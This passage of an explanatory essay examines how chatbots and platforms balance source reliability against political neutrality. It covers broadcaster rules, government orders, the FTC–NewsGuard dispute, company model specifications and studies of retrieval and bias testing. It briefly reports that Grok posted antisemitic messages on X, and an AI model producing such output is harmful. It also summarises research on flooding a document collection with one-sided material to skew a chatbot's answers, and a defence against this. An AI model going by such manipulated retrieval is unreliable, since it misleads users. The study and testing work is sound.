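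Readers usually could not tell which sources, if any, Grok had relied on for a verdict, because only 30.4% of its replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Community Notes are easier to check because they can include links to sources, but X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about.

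## Rules set by governments, platforms and AI companies

Users rarely know why a chatbot or news feed chose a source, but many institutions have written rules on how to treat political views fairly. British broadcasters have had such rules for decades and had to deal with false balance long before AI companies did.

### The BBC and due impartiality

The BBC must be impartial, but it does not have to give every view equal time. Its standard is "due impartiality", which its *Guidance* defines as impartiality that is "adequate and appropriate to the output". What is appropriate depends on the subject, the audience's likely expectations, and any signposting that shapes those expectations. An older edition of the guidelines said that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but that leaving out an important perspective could make the BBC look partial.

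In 2018 the BBC applied this to climate change in a briefing for its journalists. It accepted the position of the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, as the best available science. It told staff "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate", though sceptics could still appear in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. This separates an established finding from the policy questions that follow from it, which Boykoff and Boykoff had blurred. The BBC also warned its journalists against overstatement. They could say that climate change makes a type of storm more frequent, but needed proof to say it had caused a particular storm.

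Due weight is a neutral procedure, but the current guidelines also set a requirement for results. According to the BBC's *Impartiality*, the BBC must ensure that no significant strand of thought is missing or under-represented across its output as a whole. A broadcaster can meet both requirements by spreading views over time. One programme on whether carbon taxes cut emissions can follow the evidence, and another can let opponents argue that the tax is unfair. Ofcom, the British media regulator, has proposed similar rules for the BBC's online material, which would apply to a single item or a series of linked ones. A chatbot has less room to spread views over time, because many users will see only one answer.

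The BBC's rule works best when a body like the IPCC has already summarised the evidence. Most political claims have no such summary, so the editor has to judge what the consensus is. The guidelines that took effect in September 2025 put the chapter on impartiality before the one on accuracy. In *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, Broadcast interpreted this as making impartiality the BBC's first priority. The chapter order doesn't determine what an editor should do when the two conflict, though they should conflict less often under a due weight rule than under an equal time rule.

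### Facebook's ranking changes of 2017 and 2018

In late 2017 Facebook was preparing to show users less political news. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that policy executives had worried about the effect on right-leaning publishers, including the Daily Wire. According to the Journal, engineers then redesigned the change so that it affected left-leaning sites more than originally planned, and Mark Zuckerberg approved it. Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020) quotes the passage, in which the Journal named Mother Jones among the affected sites.

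Mother Jones then published its own investigation, *Facebook Manipulated the News You See to Appease Republicans, Insiders Say* (2020). A former employee told the magazine that Facebook had tested the first version and found it would greatly reduce the reach of right-wing "junk sites". Executives sent the engineers back to soften the effect. The engineers presented the second version in January 2018, with slides showing its impact on about a dozen publishers, including Mother Jones as a loser and the Daily Wire as a winner.

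Facebook denied that it had made changes "with the intent of impacting individual publishers". A spokesperson told Salon (2020) that many teams had reviewed each update to make sure its rationale was clear and consistent, and that Facebook could explain it to all publishers. This defence of the procedure doesn't contradict the main allegation, because a company can adjust a rule to help one political group without aiming at any individual publisher.

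If the reports are right, Facebook gave up neutral procedures for something closer to neutral outcomes. If more of the junk sites were on the right, engineers could even out the losses only by sparing some of them or demoting better sites on the left. The final formula could still treat every publisher identically, so nobody could detect the political adjustment by reading it.

The evidence is limited because both reports relied on unnamed insiders, and Mother Jones had lost readers and income from the changes it was investigating. The Journal described the original plan as a reduction in political news, not a quality filter. Test results broken down by site quality would show how much reliability Facebook gave up, but they are not public.

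### Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking

Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed its approach more openly in January 2025, when it announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that experts have biases like everyone else, and that these had affected what fact-checkers chose to check and how. He also objected that a bad verdict brought a prominent label and reduced the post's reach. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created.

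Kaplan estimated that one or two in ten of Meta's content removals might be mistakes, but that figure was about Meta's own moderation, not the fact-checkers. To show that the fact-checkers were biased, Meta would have needed to compare how they treated equally misleading posts from each side. A higher number of verdicts against conservatives would not be enough, because unbiased fact-checkers would also produce that result if conservatives posted more misleading content.

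Meta replaced its fact-checking programme with notes written by users, and adopted X's bridging algorithm to select them. The algorithm doesn't guarantee equal outcomes for the two parties, and on X it approved more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'. Meta also decided that a note would not reduce a post's reach. A wrong note therefore does less harm to the person who posted, but a false post can keep spreading as fast as before, even after users from both sides have agreed that it is misleading.

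### The US order on "neutral, nonpartisan tools"

In July 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

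The order treats truth and neutrality as goals that support each other. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. In that case, removing the ideology would also have made the pictures more accurate. But the order does not address the harder case, in which the most accurate answer or the most reliable set of sources favours one party.

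A developer who filters sources by reliability has a reasonable defence under the order's wording. The order bans developers only from *intentionally* building in ideological judgements, and a filter can produce a partisan imbalance that nobody wanted. Vendors can also meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question), specifications or evaluations. A critic could reply that the source rating is itself an ideological judgement, and the order provides no test for deciding who is right.

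The order's own principles may also conflict. It associates DEI with concepts that include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Both have political uses, but researchers also study them empirically, for instance by sending employers identical job applications under different names. A model that accurately summarised such experiments would satisfy the first principle, but someone might still accuse it of breaking the second.

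In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes the principle look more even-handed, although the order itself did not change. Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and obtain from vendors at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for the results of bias tests, the instructions a model follows when reliable information is contradictory, and features that make it cite its sources, among other things. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor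 then pays to remove the model.

Vought mainly suggests testing for bias by comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. This works well for questions of value. A model that writes a persuasive essay for a carbon tax but refuses to write one against it is probably biased. On questions of fact, it can penalise accuracy. If one prompt asks for proof that vaccines cause autism and the other for proof that they don't, two equally confident answers would treat both sides equally, but one would be false.

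The guidance comes closest to ranking the principles in a footnote, where Vought writes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. This is sensible, but few people would expect the two principles to conflict in such a tool. Agencies have to settle the difficult cases themselves. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May 2026. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it.

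### The government's dispute with NewsGuard

The US government has also challenged the use of source ratings in advertising. Companies don't want their ads to appear beside hoaxes, so advertising agencies have used ratings such as NewsGuard's to choose which websites to advertise on. A low rating can therefore cost a publisher advertising revenue.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records from NewsGuard going back to 2018, including records of its methods, its customers and its communications with them. The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. When it announced the resulting case, it alleged that from 2018 the largest agencies had adopted a common standard against "misinformation" instead of competing with different ones, and that firms like NewsGuard had used the label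 to cut off money to disfavoured political views.

NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to withdraw the demand and sued in February 2026. It argues that the investigation violates the First Amendment by retaliating against its journalism, and rests on the false premise that NewsGuard's ratings disfavour conservatives. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the government may not decide what counts as the right balance of private expression or "un-bias" it. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash the United States Federal Trade Commission’s Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) also cites a letter in which Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr called the company part of a "censorship cartel".

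FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected these arguments in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard's ratings could not be the reason for the investigation, because its demand was one of 17 outstanding and other recipients had not published the same kind of speech. He added that only a court could enforce the demand, that staff had narrowed it, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, which Ferguson considered an ordinary burden.

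Both sides have a serious point. If every large agency relies on one rating, a publisher can lose most of its advertising because of one mistake, and competition law has a proper role in preventing that kind of coordination. But some of Ferguson's public complaints were about the political fairness of the ratings, which has no direct bearing on whether NewsGuard's customers colluded. In December 2024 he wrote that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

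The settlements do more than stop collusion. Under the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026), which lasts ten years, the agency Dentsu may not, even when acting alone, direct clients' spending using lists or ratings based on political viewpoints. The definition of these viewpoints includes "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting", and a separate clause covers a publisher's adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party. Dentsu can still avoid fraudulent content, and can use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but it can't offer one client's list to another. It admitted no wrongdoing.

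These terms treat a judgement that a news report is false as a kind of political opinion. Unless a client asks it to consider reliability, the agency can choose between publishers by price or audience but not by accuracy. This protects careless publishers from sound ratings as well as protecting publishers from biased ones. The FTC agreed similar terms with WPP and Publicis in April 2026, and had earlier imposed them on Omnicom when it merged with a rival.

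The FTC then dropped its demand to NewsGuard, telling the court that the settlements had removed the need for the records. It also withdrew its demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made things worse by closing off more of its customers. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues because, in her view, NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, arguing in its June brief that the financial burden restricts its speech, as summarised in MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). The appeals court questioned its lawyer about that harm in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, and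 the appeal still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

### What AI companies have written down

Vendors can satisfy part of the executive order by disclosing their models' instructions, so the companies' own documents now have some legal importance. These documents change often, and each rule below comes from a particular version.

OpenAI's rule is the closest to Wikipedia's due weight rule. It appears in the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, in a section titled "Assume an objective point of view". The model should follow the evidence on factual questions. When a question depends on values, it should present the strongest case for each significant view, drawing on reliable sources, and make clear how much support each view has. OpenAI doesn't say who decides which sources are reliable. Its test of political bias, published in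 October 2025, left out web search, where that decision matters most.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should give balanced information, use neutral wording and not volunteer its own opinions on contested political questions. It also rules out false balance. Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear, and be reticent only where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. This standard is difficult to apply because partisans often disagree about who counts as informed. The constitution recommends scepticism towards low-quality websites but doesn't name any. Anthropic's published test of even-handedness uses paired prompts to measure whether Claude helps both sides equally well and acknowledges counterarguments, but not whether its factual claims are true.

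xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts. In mid-2025 these told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". One version also encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in July 2025 after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. The instruction about sources is nearer to neutrality of outcome than the other companies' rules, because every party should be represented whatever its sources are like. It gives no guidance on what Grok should do if one party's sources are much less accurate than another's, and suspicion of the media in general doesn't help to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

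For the chatbot that had nine reliable articles for a carbon tax and four against, the answer would depend partly on which company's rule it followed. Under OpenAI's rule, it would use those 13 articles and explain how much support each view has. Anthropic's rule would lead to much the same answer on whether the tax cuts emissions, but a more balanced one on whether it is fair. Under xAI's rule, Grok might search for more articles against the tax, and its answer would then depend on whether it checked them.

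## Methods for combining reliability with fair representation

AI companies have published little guidance on what a system should do when one political side's sources score lower for reliability than the other's. Developers can choose among several procedures, some of which give up much less reliability than others.

Suppose a chatbot has room for four documents in its answer about a carbon tax. Its search finds six left-leaning candidates and six right-leaning ones. A source rating gives their outlets these invented scores out of 100:

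| Side | Scores |
|---|---|
| Left | 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70 |
| Right | 84, 75, 60, 45, 30, 20 |

The average is about 85 on the left and 52 on the right. A developer who looked only at these averages might expect any right-leaning document to make the answer much worse. But the result depends on which documents the system picks:

| Selection | Scores | Left to right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
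| Top four overall | 95, 92, 90, 85 | 4 to 0 | 90.5 |
| Left's best three, right's best one | 95, 92, 90, 84 | 3 to 1 | 90.25 |
| Best two from each side | 95, 92, 84, 75 | 2 to 2 | 86.5 |
| Left's best two, right's weakest two | 95, 92, 30, 20 | 2 to 2 | 59.25 |

Including the right's best document lowers the average by a quarter of a point, and including its best two lowers it by four points. The last two selections have the same political balance, but their averages are more than 27 points apart. So a system can represent a view without using its weakest sources. Using them would be unfair to the right as well as bad for accuracy, since readers would see the worst available version of its case.

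The lowest score in a selection matters as well as the average, because one bad document can put a false claim into the answer. The lowest score is 75 when the system takes the best two documents from each side and 20 when it takes the right's weakest two.

### Four ways to choose the documents

A minimum reliability score removes every document below a cut-off. It protects users from the worst outlets, and a developer can easily publish and explain it. But it doesn't determine the political mix. With a cut-off of 60, six left-leaning documents and three right-leaning ones pass. If the system then takes the four highest-scoring documents, all of them come from the left. If it takes the four most relevant, between one and four could be left-leaning, and the average score could be as low as 71.25. A cut-off also excludes good new outlets that nobody has rated.

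Under due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Outlets that copied the same agency report should count as one source. If the nine documents that pass are a fair sample of reliable sources, the ratio is two to one, which rounds to three documents for one side and one for the other. Due weight protects readers from false balance but gives up equality between the parties. It suits questions of fact better than questions of value.

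A developer can instead set a minimum reliability score and take equal numbers of documents from each side above it. With a cut-off of 60, this method selects the best two from each side. It works well for questions of value when both sides have enough good documents, but it would create false balance on a settled question of fact. The cut-off must also leave enough documents to choose from. At 80, only one right-leaning document passes, so the system must leave a place empty or give up equal numbers.

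The last procedure guarantees each view its best available source and fills the remaining places by score. In the example, this gives the same four documents as due weight. The two procedures differ when a view's best source is poor. If the right's best document scored 45, a due weight rule with a minimum of 60 would exclude it, while this procedure would still include it. This procedure protects minority views and can handle more than two views, but it doesn't guarantee any level of quality. Someone also has to decide which views qualify, or any fringe theory could get one of the four places.

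If a developer knew how accurate each source was on a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic weights would be better than any of these procedures. Source ratings don't supply that information, so developers need simpler rules.

### Attribution without endorsement

After choosing its documents, a chatbot can use attribution without endorsement, which means reporting that someone holds a view without presenting the view as true. For example, it could write that a hauliers' association expects the carbon tax to double fuel prices, and then add that the official estimate is a 6% rise.

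This lets users see a claim they may already have heard, along with the evidence against it. But it takes up space and repeats claims that may be false. It works only if the system also identifies which conclusion most of the evidence supports.

A general instruction to be balanced doesn't ensure that the system will add this information. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how language models handle conflicting documents, instructs the model to hedge and to consider all perspectives if they exist. The prompt includes no instruction to judge which documents are more reliable, so a model could follow it and still present a well-supported figure and an invented one as two perspectives.

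Attribution also requires knowing who publishes a source. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that sites of unknown origin were targeting important US House races. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. If a chatbot attributes a claim to a site with a local-sounding name, readers may think a local newspaper made it. When nobody knows who runs a site, the chatbot should say so or leave the site out.

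### When a view has no good source

Now suppose that all six right-leaning documents score below 50. The right response depends on why there is no good source.

The claim may be false. If no reliable outlet reports that the carbon tax has closed half the country's power stations, the most likely reason is that the tax hasn't done so. The system should not include the claim for the sake of balance. If many people believe it, the system can mention it to correct it.

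If the view is about values, the system can look beyond news outlets. A party's platform, a speech in parliament or an academic book may contain a better case against the tax than any news site does. A platform is the best evidence of what the party wants, whatever a rater thinks of the party's website, but the system should still check any figures in the platform.

Sometimes nobody has investigated the question. This is common in local politics, where a partisan website may be the only outlet to have covered a candidate. The system should then tell the user that it found no independent reporting, rather than fill the gap with whatever is available.

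An outlet's rating could also be wrong, or too general for the question. For instance, if a low-rated outlet has published a genuine court document, the system can cite the document directly.

In all these cases, the system should tell users that it looked for sources supporting one side and found none that met its standard. Otherwise they can't tell whether a one-sided answer reflects the evidence or a careless search.

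### An experiment with balanced documents

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of people flooding a document collection with accurate but one-sided material, which fact-checking can't detect because every claim is true. The paper tests a system that takes equal numbers of documents from each side.

The researchers asked 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. A language model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The researchers then added one-sided documents to the collection. At the highest dose, these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents that argued about a topic.

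Their remedy works between the search and the writing of the answer. A small classifier labels the 20 most relevant documents as for, against or neutral. The system keeps the two most relevant on each side and one neutral document, and looks as far as the fiftieth search result if it is short of any kind. An extra instruction tells the model that its documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. The table shows the average scores at the highest dose:

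| Method | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The choice of documents mattered much more than the instruction. This makes sense because the model had to write only from the documents it received, so it could not add arguments they lacked, whatever the instruction. Choosing five documents at random from the top 20 hardly helped, with scores of +0.330 and −0.234.

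Yang and colleagues also checked whether balancing made ordinary answers worse, using the collection without the added documents. A language model rated the answers on five-point scales, with the method that produced each answer hidden. Coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51, while verifiable accuracy went from 4.79 to 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two human judges compared 50 pairs of answers and also preferred the balanced ones.

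These results are encouraging for disputes where both sides have accurate material. They don't show what happens when one side's documents are unreliable, because the questions had no agreed answer and the added documents were factual. Human annotators checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources.

The method ranks documents by relevance, not reliability. In the carbon tax example, it could choose the right-leaning documents that score 30 and 20 if they matched the question best. A developer could prevent this by applying a minimum score before balancing. The instruction to weigh both sides equally would also need to change for questions of fact, where it could produce false balance.

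The classifier also sometimes mistakes support for opposition. When the added documents were in favour, at least one of the five chosen documents was mislabelled for 30.5% of the questions. If one side still has too few documents after 50 results, the system fills the remaining places with the most relevant documents of any kind, so the imbalance can return without the user knowing.

Including equal numbers of documents from each side would limit how much a political network gains by publishing more than its rivals, as the progressive sites in NewsGuard's election audit did. But the network could still supply all the documents for its own side. Limiting the number of documents from each owner would help, if the developer can find out who owns each site.

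### Whether people accept the sources

A reliable answer is of little use if people reject its sources. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, studied how links affected people's opinions of 41,128 Community Notes, most of which contained a link. They measured the share of raters who found each note helpful, not whether the bridging algorithm published it.

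The odds of a helpful vote were 2.70 times as high for notes that linked to an outside source. For example, if 40% of raters found a note without a link helpful, about 64% would find a similar note with a link helpful. The source's political bias mattered much less. Notes that linked to a highly biased site were about 7% less likely to seem helpful than those that linked to a site with little bias. This difference appeared for both left- and right-leaning sources, but was somewhat larger for left-leaning ones.

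The study can't prove that links cause approval, because people who add links may also write better notes. The bias ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check and partly reflect accuracy, although the results were consistent when the researchers controlled for factual reporting. Approval also isn't the same as quality. Raters preferred notes that linked to fact-checkers or social media posts, and were less favourable to notes that linked to scientific papers. A developer who maximised only approval might therefore cite too little science.

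People can accept a correction from a source they consider partisan. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 216 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines on a seven-point scale. Some saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers described as liberal, on the false headlines, and others saw identical warnings from a conservative "Red Fact-Checker". Ratings of false headlines averaged 3.31 without a warning, 2.34 with a warning from the participant's own side and 2.31 with one from the other side.

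Conservatives rated false headlines that favoured liberals an average of 2.45 without a warning and 1.73 with one from the liberal fact-checker. They may have found a fact-checker especially convincing when it rejected a story that helped its own side. Liberals showed no equivalent effect. This difference needs replication because the study used only six false headlines, but the main result suggests that a system can disclose a source's politics without making that source's corrections useless.

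He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found something similar with two versions of a fact-checking chatbot they built with GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and Mother Jones and adopted a liberal perspective, while the other searched right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and adopted a conservative one. Both had to cite a fact-checking service where possible. In two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again.

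| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People moved toward the chatbot's verdict whether or not they shared its politics, with one modest exception. In the first study, trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. People also followed wrong verdicts, and when a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict.

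The left-leaning version correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, depending on the study, and the right-leaning version 80% to 86%. For false headlines, the figures were 90% to 91% for the left-leaning version and 85% to 91% for the right-leaning one. The versions differed in their instructions as well as their outlets, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the outlets. Access to fact-checking services probably made both versions more accurate than their news outlets alone would have.

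When participants in the second study could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. A company that matched users with chatbots that shared their politics could therefore give conservatives more errors, many of which they would probably believe. The experiments suggest that matching wouldn't make the chatbots much more persuasive. One shared system that uses the best sources from both sides seems better.

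### Reliability labels inside chatbots

Labels let a system show weak sources while warning users about them. Users can still choose what to read and no publisher is excluded, but errors can still reach people who ignore the warnings. Labels also reproduce any bias in the ratings they are based on.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people were more confident in their answers when an AI system provided sources, but often didn't check the links. A bad source can therefore make an answer more convincing to someone who never opens it, which is a good reason to put the warning right beside the citation.

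NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would show a trust score beside every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites TASS, for example, the user sees that NewsGuard gives the Russian state news agency 15 out of 100 and advises "maximum caution". NewsGuard sells the extension for $4.95 a month, and its announcement includes no evidence that the labels change what people believe. Users who don't install the extension don't see the scores, and they may be the ones who think least about sources.

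*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022), an independent experiment with similar labels, gives reason for caution. The researchers added labels to people's social media feeds and search results, and after three weeks they could not detect any average change in how much low-quality news people read. The labels also did not reduce belief in popular misinformation about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who had read the most misinformation showed some sign of improvement, which matters because a few people read and share so much of it.

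Results could differ for chatbots, which place a few citations next to a finished answer. Users might notice the label more there, but the answer has already combined the sources, so they can't tell from a low score beside one link which sentences to doubt. A more useful label would mark the claims that depend on the weak source.

In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that uses only sources the company rates as generally reliable, which in practice means those above a minimum score. About 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources it has rated qualify. NewsGuard says these include opinion sites from across the political spectrum, and that it has trained the chatbot to report all sides even-handedly.

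The announcement doesn't include a political breakdown of the 12,000 sources or an independent test of the answers. Low NewsGuard scores are concentrated on the right, so the minimum score probably removes more right-leaning outlets than left-leaning ones. With thousands of sources, there should still be plenty of good conservative material. Whether users see it depends on how the chatbot chooses among the sources that pass.

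### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues look at the problem more broadly. They propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality. The table applies each one to a user who asks whether the country should have a carbon tax:

| Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | An explanation of what a carbon tax is | The user's question remains unanswered |
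| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | The answer can be long and create false balance |
| Output transparency | An answer with a warning about its bias | The answer can still sway the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The same treatment as any other user | The answer ignores personal needs |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that suits the user's politics | It reinforces the user's biases |
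| System transparency | Published information about the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of systems with different biases | The systems contradict one another, and some may spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues judge the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user control. Accuracy is not a separate criterion, so a technique can do well even if the system's sources are poor.

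The researchers tested only the four techniques that apply to a single answer, from refusal to output transparency. Their main results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. They decided which technique suited each type of question, then measured how often the models used it. For instance, they wanted direct answers to questions about voting procedures and universal rights, and several viewpoints on matters of political opinion.

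GPT-4o matched their choices most closely. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions and answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly. Claude was more cautious, giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions about universal rights, which came from the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and avoiding another 16.7%. R1 took a side without disclosing any bias on about 21% of the political opinion questions.

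These figures depend on the researchers' opinion of what each question required, which they acknowledge is subjective. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and agreed with human judges on 75% of a sample. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the ranking. But the classification covers only how an answer handled viewpoints, so a model could present several views on a tax and get every figure wrong without losing credit.

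### Testing for accuracy and even-handedness together

Uniform neutrality suggests one half of a better test. Fisher and colleagues write it as

$$M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$$

Here *M* is the system's answer to question *x*, and *K* and *L* are two sets of details that should not affect it. For example, someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally helpful answer in a conservative state and a liberal one. A tester can also reverse the political direction of a request, as in the companies' paired prompts, and check that the system complies equally with both versions and that its answers are equally detailed and persuasive.

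For questions of fact, the matched claims need equally strong evidence, or the test will penalise accuracy. A fair pair might be claims that two governors from different parties broke the same spending rule, each supported by a court judgment. If the system states one offence plainly and describes the other as an allegation, the difference suggests political bias.

The other half of the test is accuracy. A tester needs true and false claims that would help each side, which makes four groups. Suppose each group has 100 claims, and three systems get these numbers right:

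| Claims | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, helps the left | 95 | 89 | 60 |
| True, helps the right | 80 | 88 | 60 |
| False, helps the left | 85 | 89 | 60 |
| False, helps the right | 95 | 89 | 60 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **88.75%** | **88.75%** | **60%** |

X and Y have the same overall accuracy, but 35 of X's 45 errors hurt the right. X rejects 20 true claims that help the right and accepts 15 false ones that help the left. Y makes 23 errors that hurt the right and 22 that hurt the left. Z is perfectly even-handed but much less accurate than either. Publishing only overall accuracy would hide X's bias, and publishing only the gap between the sides would make Z look best.

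He and colleagues show how to build such a set of claims. They collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and asked 356 people how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. After removing the neutral ones, they drew 33 headlines for each of the four groups. That was enough for their experiment on trust, but a public test of a chatbot would need more. If a system gets 30 of 33 right on one side and 28 of 33 on the other, the gap is six percentage points, but it comes from only two headlines.

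Testers should also score the sources separately, because a system can reach the right answer from a bad source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measured the shares of four chat assistants' citations that led to credible and non-credible sites. Users presented the same claim while posing either as fact-checkers or as people who believed it. The choice of assistant affected source quality more than the user's attitude did, but attitude still had a small but significant effect, which a test using only neutral questions would miss.

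Someone has to decide which claims are true, and critics will object if all the judges come from one side. A panel with members of both parties could review the claims and the evidence before the test, and drop any claim if the evidence is too weak to judge it. Supporters of each side could also judge whether an answer included their side's best arguments, since they know those arguments better than their opponents do.

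Developers should then publish the error rates for all four groups, along with the number of claims in each group and the version of the system. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would describe a model's leanings on different kinds of issue, and error rates by side would fit well on it. Developers should also report how often the system refused to answer or gave an undecided verdict. Otherwise a system could lower its error rate for one side by declining to judge that side's claims.
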